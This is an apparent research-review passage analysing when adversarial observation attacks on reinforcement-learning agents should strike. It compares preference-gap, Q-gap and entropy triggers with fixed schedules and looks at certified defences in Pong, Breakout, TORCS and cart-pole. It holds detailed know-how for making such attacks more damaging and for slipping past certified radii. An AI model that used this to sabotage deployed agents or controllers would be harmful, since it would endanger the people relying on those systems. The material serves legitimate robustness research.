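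In one cart-pole episode, the learned attacker waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted away from vertical, then jammed for about 0.32 seconds until it fell. The one-step rule jammed from the start and needed 0.64 seconds of jamming. Waiting reduced the jamming needed, but a rule that attacks at any predicted increase can't take advantage of this.

The periodic attacker used less jamming time per crash than the one-step rule in 7 of the 12 combinations of machine and controller, although it took no account of the state. It also beat the learned attacker on two of the drone controllers. Haroon and colleagues explain that its rhythm happened to match the intervals at which these controllers sent their commands. The learned attacker's results against the same two controllers also varied widely between its three training runs. But the periodic attacker never caused a crash against the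 conventional controller of the cart and pole.

The one-step rule might have done better with another threshold. Haroon and colleagues set it to zero, so any predicted increase started an eight-step jam, and the rule jammed almost continuously. They could have tested a range of thresholds, as Lin and colleagues did with β, to see whether a more selective rule would beat the fixed interval. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a threshold of zero than against one-step rules in general.

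### Timing rules as baselines in newer attacks

He and colleagues used the preference rule and the value rule as baselines in their 2026 experiments, though they criticise both because their thresholds are hard to set. The table gives the victims' average scores in Breakout, so lower numbers mean more damage. In the last two columns, the attacker had no access to the victim and computed its perturbations on a substitute agent.

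| Attack | DQN, with access | PPO, with access | DQN, substitute | PPO, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM at every step | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| Value rule | 31 | 38 | 88 | 95 |
| Preference rule | 58 | 44 | 68 | 69 |

When the attacker had access to the victim, the value rule did slightly more damage than FGSM applied at every step, and the preference rule did the least. He and colleagues nevertheless write that the timed attacks were less effective. When the attacker used a substitute agent, the order reversed, and the preference rule did the most damage.

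This reversal is hard to interpret because the table doesn't give attack rates, so the preference rule may have attacked 10% of the steps or 60%. Lin and colleagues' original attack also computes its perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's method instead of FGSM. Another attack using this method was particularly stable when it relied on a substitute, according to He and colleagues. The preference rule's advantage in the last two columns may therefore come from the perturbations rather than the timing.

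He and colleagues' attack did more damage than any of these, lowering the DQN agent's score to 6.6 with access and 28 without. But it perturbs every step, using a network that takes earlier states and perturbations into account. Better perturbations can therefore matter more than a simple timing rule, but this result doesn't show that the rules chose the wrong steps. A direct test would apply the new perturbations only at the steps the preference rule selects.

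Timing also can't make much difference to the score when the perturbations themselves fail. In Pong, He and colleagues attacked a DQN agent that had trained with perturbed observations. It scored 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under FGSM at every step, 16.1 under the value rule and 15.1 under the preference rule.

He and colleagues add that the timed attacks are slow. In Pong, FGSM took 5.3 milliseconds per perturbed image, the value rule 8.5 and the preference rule 13.4. They divided the total time by the number of perturbed images, so each rule's average includes the time it spent scoring steps it didn't attack. If the preference rule attacked 25% of the steps, 13.4 milliseconds per attack would be about 3.4 milliseconds per game step, less than for FGSM. A fair comparison should therefore use the total computing time for an episode.

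Zhang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tests attacks on agents with world models, which are learned simulations of the environment that an agent uses to plan. The attacks perturb every frame, only the first half of the episode, only the second half, or every nth frame, without using scores or thresholds. If both halves have the same length, attacking either one takes the same number of perturbations, so a difference in damage comes from when they occur. Most tests of the preference rule lack this kind of matched comparison, although the benchmark doesn't include a gap rule.

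Early perturbations do lasting harm to these agents. This is also a problem for the Q-gap, which assumes that the victim acts normally after the attacked step. An early step with a small gap may therefore be a better target than a later step with a large one.

Fixed schedules also make it easier to compare victims. Zhang and colleagues can perturb the same frame numbers for all four types of agent in their benchmark. A trigger based on scores from the victim's network would give each agent a different schedule and probably a different number of attacks. An agent could then appear more robust only because its scores rarely reached the threshold.

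## Does a strong preference mean that a wrong action is costly?

A preference gap close to 1 shows that the victim almost always takes the same action in that state. Lin and colleagues infer that the victim would lose reward by acting differently, and they write in the caption to their Pong example that a large gap implies an immediate reward. Checking this inference requires measuring how much reward the victim loses by taking a wrong action, using returns rather than action probabilities.

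### The loss from one wrong action

If nobody interferes, the victim's expected return from state s is V(s). If an attacker forces action a′ in that state and the victim then acts normally, the expected return is Q(s,a′). The one-step loss is the difference:

ℓ(s,a′) = V(s) − Q(s,a′).

This one-step loss is the advantage of a′ with the sign reversed. A greedy victim, such as a DQN agent, always takes the action with the highest value, so V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a). If a′ is the worst action, then Q(s,a′) = minₐ Q(s,a), and the loss equals the Q-gap.

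If the victim samples its actions, forcing it to take the worse action reduces its expected return by slightly less than the Q-gap, because it would sometimes have picked that action anyway. In the Pong example, the values were 0.7 for up and −0.9 for down, so the Q-gap is 1.6. V was 0.62, so forcing the agent down reduces its expected return by 0.62 − (−0.9) = 1.52. With two actions, this loss is always the Q-gap multiplied by the probability of the better action, here 0.95 × 1.6.

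The calculation needs accurate action values for the victim's own policy. DQN is trained to estimate the values of the best possible policy, but after a mistake the victim continues with its own imperfect one. If a perfect player could still save the point and the victim can't, the estimated gap is too small. Ordinary estimation errors can also add up, so if each value can be off by 0.1, the gap can be off by 0.2.

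Discounting causes a further mismatch, because Lin and colleagues want to minimise the undiscounted return. Suppose a wrong move makes the victim lose a point 100 steps later. The victim's score falls by 1, but with γ = 0.99 the move lowers the discounted return by only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A trigger based on the Q-gap therefore underweights mistakes whose effects come late.

The perturbation also has to succeed. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, defines the best perturbation δ in a state as the one that minimises

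Σₐ π(a|s + δ) Q(s,a)

within the allowed size. The altered observation determines the probabilities, while the true state determines the values. Subtracting this sum from V(s) gives the expected loss. If a perturbation raises the probability of moving down from 0.05 to 0.60, the Pong agent loses 0.55 × 1.6 = 0.88. If the perturbation leaves the probabilities unchanged, it loses nothing, however large the Q-gap.

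Finally, the attacker must not attack again, because Q(s,a′) assumes that the victim acts normally from the next step on. An attacker who perturbs a quarter of all steps breaks this condition repeatedly.

### Adding up several attacks

The exact loss from several attacks follows from the performance-difference lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Kakade and Langford used the lemma to analyse training, where an algorithm replaces one policy with another, but it holds for any two policies, including the victim's normal policy and its behaviour under attack.

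For an episode of L steps without discounting, the lemma states that

V(s₁) − E[r₁ + … + r_L] = E[ Σₜ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)) ].

V and Q are the value functions of the victim's normal policy, and both averages are over episodes under attack. The left side is the return the victim loses, and the right side is the sum of its one-step losses.

The proof takes a few lines. On average, Q(sₜ,aₜ) equals the reward rₜ plus the value of the next state, V(sₜ₊₁), so the loss at step t is on average V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁). When these losses are added over the episode, each −V(sₜ₊₁) cancels the +V(sₜ₊₁) from the next step, which leaves V(s₁) minus the rewards the victim collected. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) gives this version for fixed-length episodes. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) contains a short proof of the discounted version, in which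 later terms shrink by powers of γ.

Steps without an attack add nothing to the expected sum, because the victim follows its normal policy there and the average of Q over that policy's choices is V. The total is therefore the sum of the one-step losses at the attacked steps, evaluated in the states the victim reaches under attack. A recording of clean episodes may not contain those states.

This explains why two mistakes on the same ball can lose one point instead of two. Once the first mistake has put the ball out of reach, both actions lead to the same return, so the second mistake loses no further points.

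Attacks can also make each other more harmful. Suppose the ball will arrive in two steps, the paddle is already in the right place, and it can be one position off and still hit the ball. A hit has a value of 1 and a miss has a value of 0. One wrong move now leaves the paddle one position off, and the victim still hits the ball, so the one-step loss is 0. A second wrong move from there puts the paddle two positions off, and the victim misses, so the one-step loss is 1. The total loss is 0 + 1 = 1.

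In an episode without attacks, the paddle stays in place and the Q-gap is 0 at both steps, so a trigger with any positive threshold would never make the first attack. Pong appears to have such situations, since Sun and colleagues had to force at least two wrong actions to make the paddle miss.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an attack at a step with a clear preference helps the victim. An agent moves through a grid with a reward of 1 in one final square and a penalty of −1 in another. The best and worst routes both pass through a certain square and continue to the right. An attacker who pushes the agent off course at this square protects it from the penalty, so it is better to leave the agent alone there and mislead it later. The victim's own action values can't reveal this because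 they don't account for later attacks.

Qiaoben and colleagues point out that several earlier attacks share this assumption. They call it pessimistic because it presupposes that the attack will hardly affect the victim's later performance. They instead assume the opposite, train a second policy to collect as little reward as possible, and perturb the observations so that the victim imitates this policy.

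On the simulated robot Hopper, this method reduced the score from about 3,290 to 112. An attack using a critic trained on the victim's normal behaviour reduced it only to 2,808. On Walker2d, this method reduced the score from 4,491 to −30, while the critic-based attack reduced it to 1,299. All these attacks perturbed every step, so the results reflect the choice of wrong actions, not the timing. They suggest that the victim's normal values are a poor guide to which actions are harmful when attacks are frequent.

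With rare attacks, an attacker can get closer to the true loss by averaging one-step losses over clean episodes. Kakade and Langford bound the error of this approximation for a policy that switches to different behaviour at random steps. The same bound covers an attacker who forces wrong actions at random at a rate ρ. If ℓ̄ is the average one-step loss over the states of clean episodes and M is the largest in any state, the discounted return falls by at most

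ρ/(1 − γ) · [ℓ̄ + 2ργM / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))].

The first term is the simple estimate, and the second allows for attacks pushing the victim into worse states. With γ = 0.99, ℓ̄ = 0.05 and M = 1, one attack per thousand steps gives a simple estimate of 0.005 and a bound of 0.023. One attack per hundred steps gives 0.05 and about 1.05. The bound has to hold in every environment, so the real loss will often be much closer to the simple estimate, but that estimate becomes less reliable as the attack rate rises.

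### Confident states where a mistake is cheap

Even with a single attack, the preference gap doesn't give the one-step loss. Suppose the victim chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where α is the temperature of its policy. With two actions whose values differ by ΔQ, the better one is exp(ΔQ/α) times as likely as the other. The difference between their probabilities is then

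c(s) = (exp(ΔQ/α) − 1) / (exp(ΔQ/α) + 1) = tanh(ΔQ / 2α).

The formula has the same form as the one for a DQN's converted values, but here the probabilities determine how the agent really acts.

Suppose the two actions are worth 1.00 and 0.99, and α = 0.001. Then ΔQ/2α = 5 and c is about 0.9999. The victim almost never chooses the second action, yet it would lose only 0.01 in value by doing so. If the actions were worth 1 and 0, and α were 0.1, c would again be about 0.9999, but the victim would lose 1 by choosing the second action. A threshold on the preference gap can't separate these two states, although the loss is a hundred times as large in one as in the other, because the gap measures the difference in value relative to α.

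If the victim has two actions and α is the same in every state, c rises whenever ΔQ rises, so setting β as a quantile of the scores avoids this problem.

But α can differ between states. Wang derives the exponential relation for an optimal policy with a state-dependent constant μₛ in place of α. μₛ approaches zero as the policy's entropy in that state does. The action probabilities alone don't reveal μₛ, which may be 0.001 in one state, making a value lead of 0.01 look decisive, and 0.1 in another.

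Training can make a policy strongly prefer an action that is only slightly better. If the only goal is to maximise the return, the best policy always takes the better action, whether its expected return is higher by 0.01 or by 10, so the preference gap is 1 in both cases. Many training methods reward some randomness to keep the agent exploring. This slows the growth of the preference gap, but the final gap then also depends on the size of that reward and on how long training lasted.

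With three or more actions, the order can change even at a constant α. Take α = 0.1 and two states:

| Action values | Preference gap | Loss if the worst action is forced |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 1.0, 0.95, 0 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

In the second state, two good actions share most of the probability, which lowers the gap. A threshold of 0.8 selects only the first state, where the loss is less than a third as large.

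The victim's probabilities are more useful for choosing the perturbation than for choosing the step. Under Wang's relation, the attacker can find the most damaging perturbation in a given state by maximising

−Σₐ π(a|s + δ) log π(a|s),

which contains no action values. Within one state, μₛ multiplies all the value differences by the same positive number, so it has no effect on which perturbation is best. Between states it can differ, and a timing rule has to compare states. Lin and colleagues use the same probabilities for both purposes, but the case for using them to select the least preferred action is stronger than the case for using them to select the moment.

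An attacker with reliable action values can avoid part of the problem by using the Q-gap, which is 0.01 in the state where a wrong action does little harm and 1 in the state where it does much more.

### A straight road and a corner

Sun and colleagues appear to have found this problem in the driving simulator TORCS. They plotted the preference gap of an A3C agent alongside the score of their look-ahead method. The preference rule tended to attack between steps 65 and 95, when the car was on a straight stretch. Look-ahead favoured steps 105 to 135, when the car was close to a corner.

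They explain that the agent earns more reward on the straight, so it has a strong preference there even though the steps are not critical. Near the corner, the car is unstable, and a wrong action can easily cause a collision.

Their reward formula makes the first part of this explanation plausible. At each step, the agent receives

speed · cos(angle) − speed · distance from the centre,

where the angle is the direction of the car relative to the road. A high reward alone doesn't create a preference, because it could be equally high for every action. But the penalty for leaving the centre also grows with speed. Suppose a wrong action puts the car 0.1 units off centre for ten steps. At a speed of 100, this costs 100 × 0.1 × 10 = 100. At 50, it costs only 50. If the car recovers in both places, a mistake on the fast straight loses more reward.

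A defender of the preference rule could reply that the two methods have different purposes. Lin and colleagues want to reduce reward, whereas Sun and colleagues built look-ahead to find loss of control and measured danger by distance from the centre, so its choice of the corner is unsurprising.

This reply is fair if we consider only the trace, but a crash also reduces the return. If the car would otherwise earn 50 per step for another 280 steps, a crash would reduce the undiscounted return by 14,000, or the discounted return by about 4,700 with γ = 0.99. Either amount is far more than the 100 lost by drifting on the straight. An accurate Q-gap should therefore be larger before the corner than on the straight if one wrong action before the corner causes a crash. In the comparison of returns, look-ahead also needed one attack where the preference rule needed about 80.

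The high reward on the straight is therefore not a complete explanation. The agent's action probabilities may not have reflected how bad a mistake would be. On a straight road, one steering setting may be clearly best, while in a bend two neighbouring settings may both work, so the agent splits the probability between them. The preference gap would then fall before the corner, even though steering hard the wrong way would be disastrous. The agent may also have rarely crashed there late in training and so learned little about the consequences. Sun and colleagues do not report the action values needed to distinguish these explanations.

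How much the two scores disagree also depends on the task. In Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues computed both scores along the same episode and found similar trends. When the ball is near the paddle, the agent has a clear preference and little time to correct a mistake, so the strength of its preference and the harm from a wrong action tend to rise together. On the straight road, the agent can have an equally strong preference and still have plenty of time to recover.

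### Costly mistakes can be harder to force

A trigger that correctly finds the costliest steps may still choose badly, because a large gap can make the preferred action harder to overturn. Suppose no action value changes by more than K for each unit of perturbation size. To make the victim choose another action, the attacker has to close the gap Δ between the two values. At best, the perturbation lowers one value and raises the other at the maximum rate, so its size must be at least

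Δ / 2K.

If perturbations are limited to a size ε, the attacker cannot make the policy choose an action whose Q-value is more than 2Kε below the best. For example, suppose 2Kε is 0.5 and three states, each with two actions, have Q-gaps of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 selects only the third state, where the attack is certain to fail. The second state is the most promising target because it has the largest gap below 0.5. The attacker might therefore want an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

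For an ordinary neural network, K is difficult to determine and may be very large. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, get around this by changing the victim. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the observation, average the action values over the copies, and let the agent take the action with the highest average. Averaging limits how quickly the values can change. It also allows them to calculate a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the action provably stays the same:

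r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The size of the perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

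The radius is 0.13σ if the two values are 0.6 and 0.5, and ten times as large, 1.28σ, if they are 0.9 and 0.1. Wu and colleagues extend the formula to lower-ranked actions by replacing q₂ with the value of the action in question. For the worst action, the radius therefore grows with the same difference that the Q-gap measures.

In a state whose actions have rescaled values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the guarantee protects against the second action up to a perturbation size of 0.22σ and against the worst action up to 1.28σ. An attacker limited to 0.5σ might force the second action, which lowers the value by 0.1, but can't force the worst, which lowers it by 0.8. The Q-gap of 0.8 makes this step look like a good time to attack, but the attacker can cause at most an eighth of that loss.

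Wu and colleagues measured these radii along episodes of Pong for agents trained with several methods. The radius rose and fell periodically for all of them. They link the pattern to what they call a "confident state", such as when the ball is flying towards the paddle. The preference rule tends to attack at such moments, so this is evidence that damage and feasibility conflict in Pong, the game Lin and colleagues used to motivate their rule.

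However, the radius is only a guaranteed minimum, so a larger perturbation may or may not change the action. The guarantee is weak for Pong, where Wu and colleagues found that noise levels σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the methods. At those levels, even the favourable values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of at most about 0.04. In a four-image observation with 28,224 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.001 gives a perturbation of length 0.001 × √28,224, or about 0.17. The perturbations that halved many scores in the experiments by Huang and colleagues would therefore lie well outside the guarantee.

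The number of noisy copies also limits the guarantee. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) derives the same kind of radius for values between 0 and 1. It gives the margin of error for an average over m copies as √(ln(1/p)/2m), where p is the accepted probability of error. With 10,000 copies and p = 0.05, the margin is 0.012, so the two highest averages must differ by more than about 0.024 for the calculation to certify any radius.

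An undefended victim is much easier to attack. Lin et al. and Sun et al. both used Carlini and Wagner's method, which Sun et al. describe as succeeding on every individual input. The method searches for a small perturbation that produces the desired action, so a large preference gap may require a larger perturbation rather than cause the attack to fail. The conflict matters more when the attacker must keep perturbations below a strict limit or when the victim has trained against attacks. A direct test would record the preference gap at each step and the smallest perturbation that forces the worst action.

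For a network that outputs action probabilities directly, states where the policy is confident but a wrong action loses little return are especially poor targets. In both earlier examples with c ≈ 0.9999, the preferred action is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, and the perturbation has to overcome that ratio. If the network is equally sensitive in both states, the attack is equally difficult, but it lowers the victim's return by 1 in one state and by 0.01 in the other.

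Some defences widen the gaps deliberately. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to increase the gap between their two highest action values under noisy observations, because a larger gap gives a larger certified radius. An attacker who kept an old threshold might attack such an agent more often, at steps where the perturbation is less likely to work. The wider gap may also overstate how much reward a mistake would lose, since this training doesn't change the rewards in the environment.

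The attacker could instead estimate which actions a perturbation of the permitted size can cause in each state, and score the state by the largest one-step loss from any of those actions. Wu and colleagues use a related idea to find a guaranteed minimum return. For a given perturbation size, their search lists every action that the certified radii don't rule out, follows each one to the next state and repeats the process. The guaranteed minimum is the lowest return on any path. Because the search follows complete paths, it also accounts for mistakes that reduce the return only in combination.

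The search requires a deterministic environment that it can replay, and the number of paths grows quickly with the number of steps. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, the search has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths to cover if it takes no shortcuts. In Pong, the search could guarantee a non-zero return only at low noise levels and for a small range of perturbation sizes.

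## Why do the rules fail when the policy is nearly indifferent?

A policy is nearly indifferent when its action probabilities or its estimated action values are almost equal in most states. The preference gap and the Q-gap are then close to zero at most steps, and the normalised entropy is close to 1. A trigger treats all such steps as unimportant. They often are, but the scores can also be flat at steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the victim's reward.

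### True indifference and a flat score

The victim is truly indifferent when all its actions lead to about the same return, such as when it steers on an empty road in Enduro or moves the paddle in Pong while the ball is far away. An attacker should not perturb these steps, because doing so takes computing time and may alert a monitor without reducing the return.

The preference gap can also be small even when the actions lead to very different results. In the Pong position where moving up is worth 0.7 and moving down −0.9, dividing all rewards by 100 changes the action values to 0.007 and −0.009. The best way to play stays the same, and a wrong move still loses the point. But the softmax at T = 1 now gives a preference gap of 0.008 instead of 0.66, so a trigger with β = 0.6 would never fire.

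An attacker can't distinguish the two cases from the score. It could force wrong actions at low-score steps in trial episodes and measure the return. If the return stays the same even after several wrong actions in a row, the indifference is probably real. This test requires a simulator or a copy of the task, and many extra episodes.

### Clustered scores make the threshold brittle

When most scores lie close together, a small change in β can move the attack rate from almost none to almost all. Suppose a victim's preference gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.005:

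| β | Attack rate |
|---|---|
| 0.065 | 0.1% |
| 0.060 | 2% |
| 0.050 | 50% |
| 0.040 | 98% |

Lowering β by 0.02 raises the attack rate from 2% to 98%. If the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same change would add only two percentage points. An attacker who tries β = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would attack the clustered victim at every step when β is 0 and never at the other values.

Entropy compresses small preferences even further. For two actions and a small preference gap c, the normalised entropy is approximately

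1 − c² / (2 ln 2).

Doubling the preference gap from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the entropy by only 0.005, from 0.998 to 0.993.

An attacker can set β from a quantile of the scores in clean episodes. A target attack rate of 2% gives a β of about 0.06 here. But if the attack leads the victim into situations where the average gap is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the rate jumps from 2% to 50%. A counter or a regularly updated quantile would limit the number of attacks, but neither shows that the selected steps matter, since an attacker using a quantile rule would attack 2% of steps even in a game where every action is equally good.

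When the gaps are this small, errors in the network can also determine which steps rank highest. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changes while DQN-type agents learn Atari games. A single network update changed it in about 10% of states, and still in about 5% late in training, when the agents were no longer improving. The changes were rarer when the gap between the two highest action values was larger.

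A deployed victim no longer changes in this way, but an attacker may compute the scores from an earlier copy or a substitute agent. Either one can play as well as the victim and still prefer different actions in many states. Schaul and colleagues did not test attacks, so the effect on a ranking of steps is an inference from their results.

### The scale of the scores

The same action values can suggest near indifference or a strong preference, depending on the softmax temperature T. For two actions whose values differ by 0.1, the tanh relation gives a preference gap of 0.05 at T = 1, 0.46 at T = 0.1 and 0.9999 at T = 0.01. The DQN agent behaves the same way in all three cases.

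Lin and colleagues set T to 1 for every game. Whether that is suitable depends on the size of the gaps. When these are much smaller than T, the preference gap for m actions is approximately

c ≈ Q-gap / (mT),

so a longer list of actions makes it smaller as well. With two actions, a difference of 0.04, the average lead of the best action that Wang and colleagues found in Seaquest, gives c = 0.02 at T = 1. With 18 actions, one of them worth 0.04 more than the rest, it gives 0.002. The real preference gaps in Seaquest may be larger, because the worst action can be worth much less than the second-best.

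Qu and colleagues probably measured a case of this problem in their entropy experiments. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents hardly responded until the threshold ζ* was close to 1, whereas the PPO agents responded at lower thresholds. Qu and colleagues infer that the difference comes from converting action values into probabilities, which they say produces a distribution with higher variance, so that far fewer frames qualify for an attack at a given threshold. By variance they presumably mean that the probability is spread over more actions, which raises the entropy.

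A calculation for two actions shows why the threshold would have to be so close to 1. At T = 1, the entropy falls below ζ* only if the action values differ by more than the following amounts:

| Threshold ζ* | Required difference in action values |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.999 | 0.07 |

If the differences never exceed 0.24, the trigger won't fire at any threshold up to 0.99. Even a difference of 0.5, half a point in Pong, won't make it fire at a threshold of 0.9.

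Qu and colleagues did not vary the temperature, so they did not test their explanation directly. The DQN agents in these two games might also need more attacks than the PPO agents before their play suffers. But attacking six frames was enough to ruin the DQN agent's play in Breakout, so the DQN agents were not robust in general. In Q*bert, another DQN agent's score fell to 0 when Qu and colleagues set the threshold to that agent's mean entropy and changed two pixels per frame. A threshold based on the agent's own scores can therefore work where a fixed one might not.

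A policy that outputs probabilities directly can be flat because some training methods add a bonus for randomness, and a large bonus flattens the probabilities as a high temperature does. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1 and the policy's temperature α is 5. The preference gap is then only 0.10. Unlike the DQN agent, this victim chooses the worse action 45% of the time, so forcing that action reduces its return by 0.55 on average instead of 1. Part of the low score is therefore justified, although a loss of 0.55 may still be worth an attack.

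The attacker can correct the scale of a DQN's scores by choosing T to match the victim's action values. If T equals the median Q-gap in clean episodes, a two-action step with that gap has a score of 0.46, whatever the units of reward. If T is too low, the attacker can't tell a small loss from a large one. At T = 0.01, for example, Q-gaps of 0.1 and 1 both give scores of almost exactly 1.

With three or more actions, lowering T can also reverse the ranking of two steps. The previous section compared a state with action values of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7 with one of 1.0, 0.95 and 0. At T = 0.1, their preference gaps are 0.86 and 0.62, so the less dangerous state ranks first. At T = 1, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.27, and the more dangerous state correctly ranks first. A high temperature makes the scores small but keeps them almost proportional to the Q-gap. An attacker who selects steps by quantile can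 therefore leave T high or rank the steps by the Q-gap.

A policy that outputs probabilities has no equally simple correction. The attacker could raise every probability to the same power and rescale them to add up to 1, which sharpens the distribution as a lower temperature would. But the policy's temperature can differ from state to state, as in the relation Wang derives, and using one power for the whole episode can't correct for that.

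### Duplicate actions

The six actions that Kos and Song checked in Pong have only three effects. Suppose the policy almost always moves up and divides its probability equally between the two versions of each movement:

(0.48, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01).

The preference gap is 0.48 − 0.01 = 0.47, so a trigger with β = 0.6 does not fire. If the attacker adds up the probabilities of actions with the same effect, the victim's behaviour is unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The gap then rises to 0.94 and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

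Adding copies of an unimportant action can have the same effect. To test how quickly networks learn when many actions have similar values, Wang and colleagues increased the number of actions in a corridor task from 5 to 10 and then 20 by adding more actions that do nothing. By the approximation c ≈ Q-gap / (mT), going from 5 actions to 20 would cut a small preference gap to a quarter of its size, even though the agent could do nothing new.

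When several of a DQN's actions have the same effect, the attacker should keep one value for each effect before applying the softmax. If moving up is worth 0.7 and moving down −0.9, this gives a preference gap of 0.66 at T = 1, however many buttons the agent has for each direction. If the attacker instead applies the softmax to every button and then adds up the probabilities for each direction, the gap rises to 0.82 with two buttons for up and one for down, and falls to 0.42 with one for up and two for down. The Q-gap doesn't need this correction.

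Merging duplicate actions also helps to judge whether a perturbation succeeded. An attack that switches the victim from one version of "up" to the other changes the network's output but not the paddle's movement. Kos and Song slightly altered one Pong frame in many ways, combining an FGSM perturbation with a random one at right angles to it, and mapped the action an agent chose for each version. The map was a patchwork in which small changes to the image led to different actions, even after they merged the duplicates. Many of the changes of action in that frame therefore altered the paddle's movement.

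Duplicate actions also do not explain most of the switches that Schaul and colleagues observed during training. The network usually switched between actions with different effects, and giving agents the full set of 18 actions in every game made little difference to how often it switched. Merging duplicates would therefore not remove all near-ties between actions.

The attacker also has to know which actions are equivalent. Two actions can have the same effect in one state but not in another. For example, pressing fire while moving changes nothing when the player can't shoot. Similar steering angles are almost but not exactly equivalent, so the attacker has to decide how close two angles must be to count as the same action. Steering left and steering right around an obstacle may be equally good, but they have different effects, so merging actions by effect leaves the probability split between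 them.

Kos and Song confirmed that duplicates exist, but their attack used V instead of the preference gap. We can therefore still only calculate how many good opportunities a preference trigger misses because of duplicates from examples such as the one above.

### Short time steps

A wrong action usually does less harm if the victim can replace it sooner. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, turned this observation into a theorem about action values. They consider an agent that controls a continuous process, such as the movement of a robot, and chooses a new action every δt seconds. If r is the reward per second and F(s,a) the speed and direction in which action a moves the state, then

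Q(s,a) = r(s,a) · δt + γ^δt · V(s′), with s′ ≈ s + F(s,a) · δt.

As δt shrinks, the reward from a single step approaches zero, the discount factor γ^δt approaches 1, and the next state s′ approaches s. If V changes smoothly from state to state, it follows that

Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(δt).

The last term shrinks at least in proportion to δt. Only this term depends on the action, so the gap between the values of any two actions shrinks too. In the limit of continuous time, all actions in a state have the same value, so the values no longer indicate which action is best.

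Suppose that holding a wrong action costs the victim 0.5 per second. The scores for two actions then depend on how often the victim chooses:

| Decisions per second | Q-gap | Preference gap at T = 1 | Q-gap divided by δt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.01 on the preference gap would trigger an attack at 10 decisions per second but not at 50. The smaller gap at the faster rate is partly correct, since a single wrong action lasts only 0.02 seconds and does little harm. But if the attacker keeps the wrong action going for a whole second, it causes a loss of about 0.5 at every rate. This requires an attack on every decision, which means 10 attacks at the slowest rate and 1,000 at the fastest, where the threshold may not trigger any of them.

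Scattering the attacks doesn't solve the problem. Tallec and colleagues also prove that if an agent replaces its normal action with a random one at a fixed rate, then as the time steps get very short, its path approaches the one produced by mixing the two movements in the same proportion. The same result applies to an attacker who forces wrong actions on a random 10% of the steps. The robot moves as if its motion were always 90% normal and 10% wrong, and a good controller may be able to correct such a small, steady push.

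Their experiments concern training, not attacks. They tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns action values for continuous actions, on simulated robots and simpler machines. With shorter time steps, it performed worse on the robots Ant and Half-Cheetah and more erratically on a pendulum. They did not test A3C or PPO, which learn action probabilities directly. These probabilities can strongly favour an action whose advantage is tiny, so an A3C agent's preference gap need not shrink along with the Q-gap. The theorem proves that action values converge, but any effect on the success of a timed attack is only an inference.

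To compensate, the attacker can divide the gap by δt, as in the last column of the table. Tallec and colleagues use the same idea in the rescaled advantage,

A(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / δt,

and prove that it approaches a useful limit that still distinguishes good actions from bad ones. A threshold on the rescaled gap can be carried over from a victim that acts 10 times per second to one that acts 50 times. For a single victim with a constant δt, dividing by it multiplies all gaps by the same number and leaves their order unchanged, so selecting steps by quantile does just as well.

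Division does not remove estimation errors. If the estimated gap is off by 0.02, the error is smaller than a true gap of 0.05 but twice as large as one of 0.01. Dividing both the gap and the error by δt = 0.02 gives a score of 0.5 with an error of 1. Tallec and colleagues therefore change the training itself. Their network learns V and the rescaled advantage separately and combines them as

Q(s,a) = V(s) + δt · A(s,a),

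with learning rates that are also proportional to δt. The dueling network has two similar branches but not the factor δt. An attacker can't add this training to a finished victim, but it could use the method to train a critic of its own. In either case, it has to know the length of the time step.

The theorem also has exceptions that matter to an attacker. A pendulum that has to swing up to a target position can reach it directly from some states but has to swing back and forth first from others. V changes abruptly at the boundary between these two groups of states. Tallec and colleagues point out that the choice of action there can make a difference that doesn't shrink with the time step. States near the boundary are promising targets because one brief mistake may force the pendulum to take the longer route. An attacker would need a critic that locates the boundary accurately, but a neural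 network may smooth out the abrupt change.

Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to agents that estimate the whole distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. They measure the gap between two actions by how far probability must be shifted to turn one action's distribution into the other's. In processes with random movement, this gap can shrink in proportion to √h, where h is the length of the time step, while the gap between the averages shrinks in proportion to h. Making the time step 100 times shorter would then reduce the gap between the averages to a hundredth, but the gap between the distributions only to a tenth.

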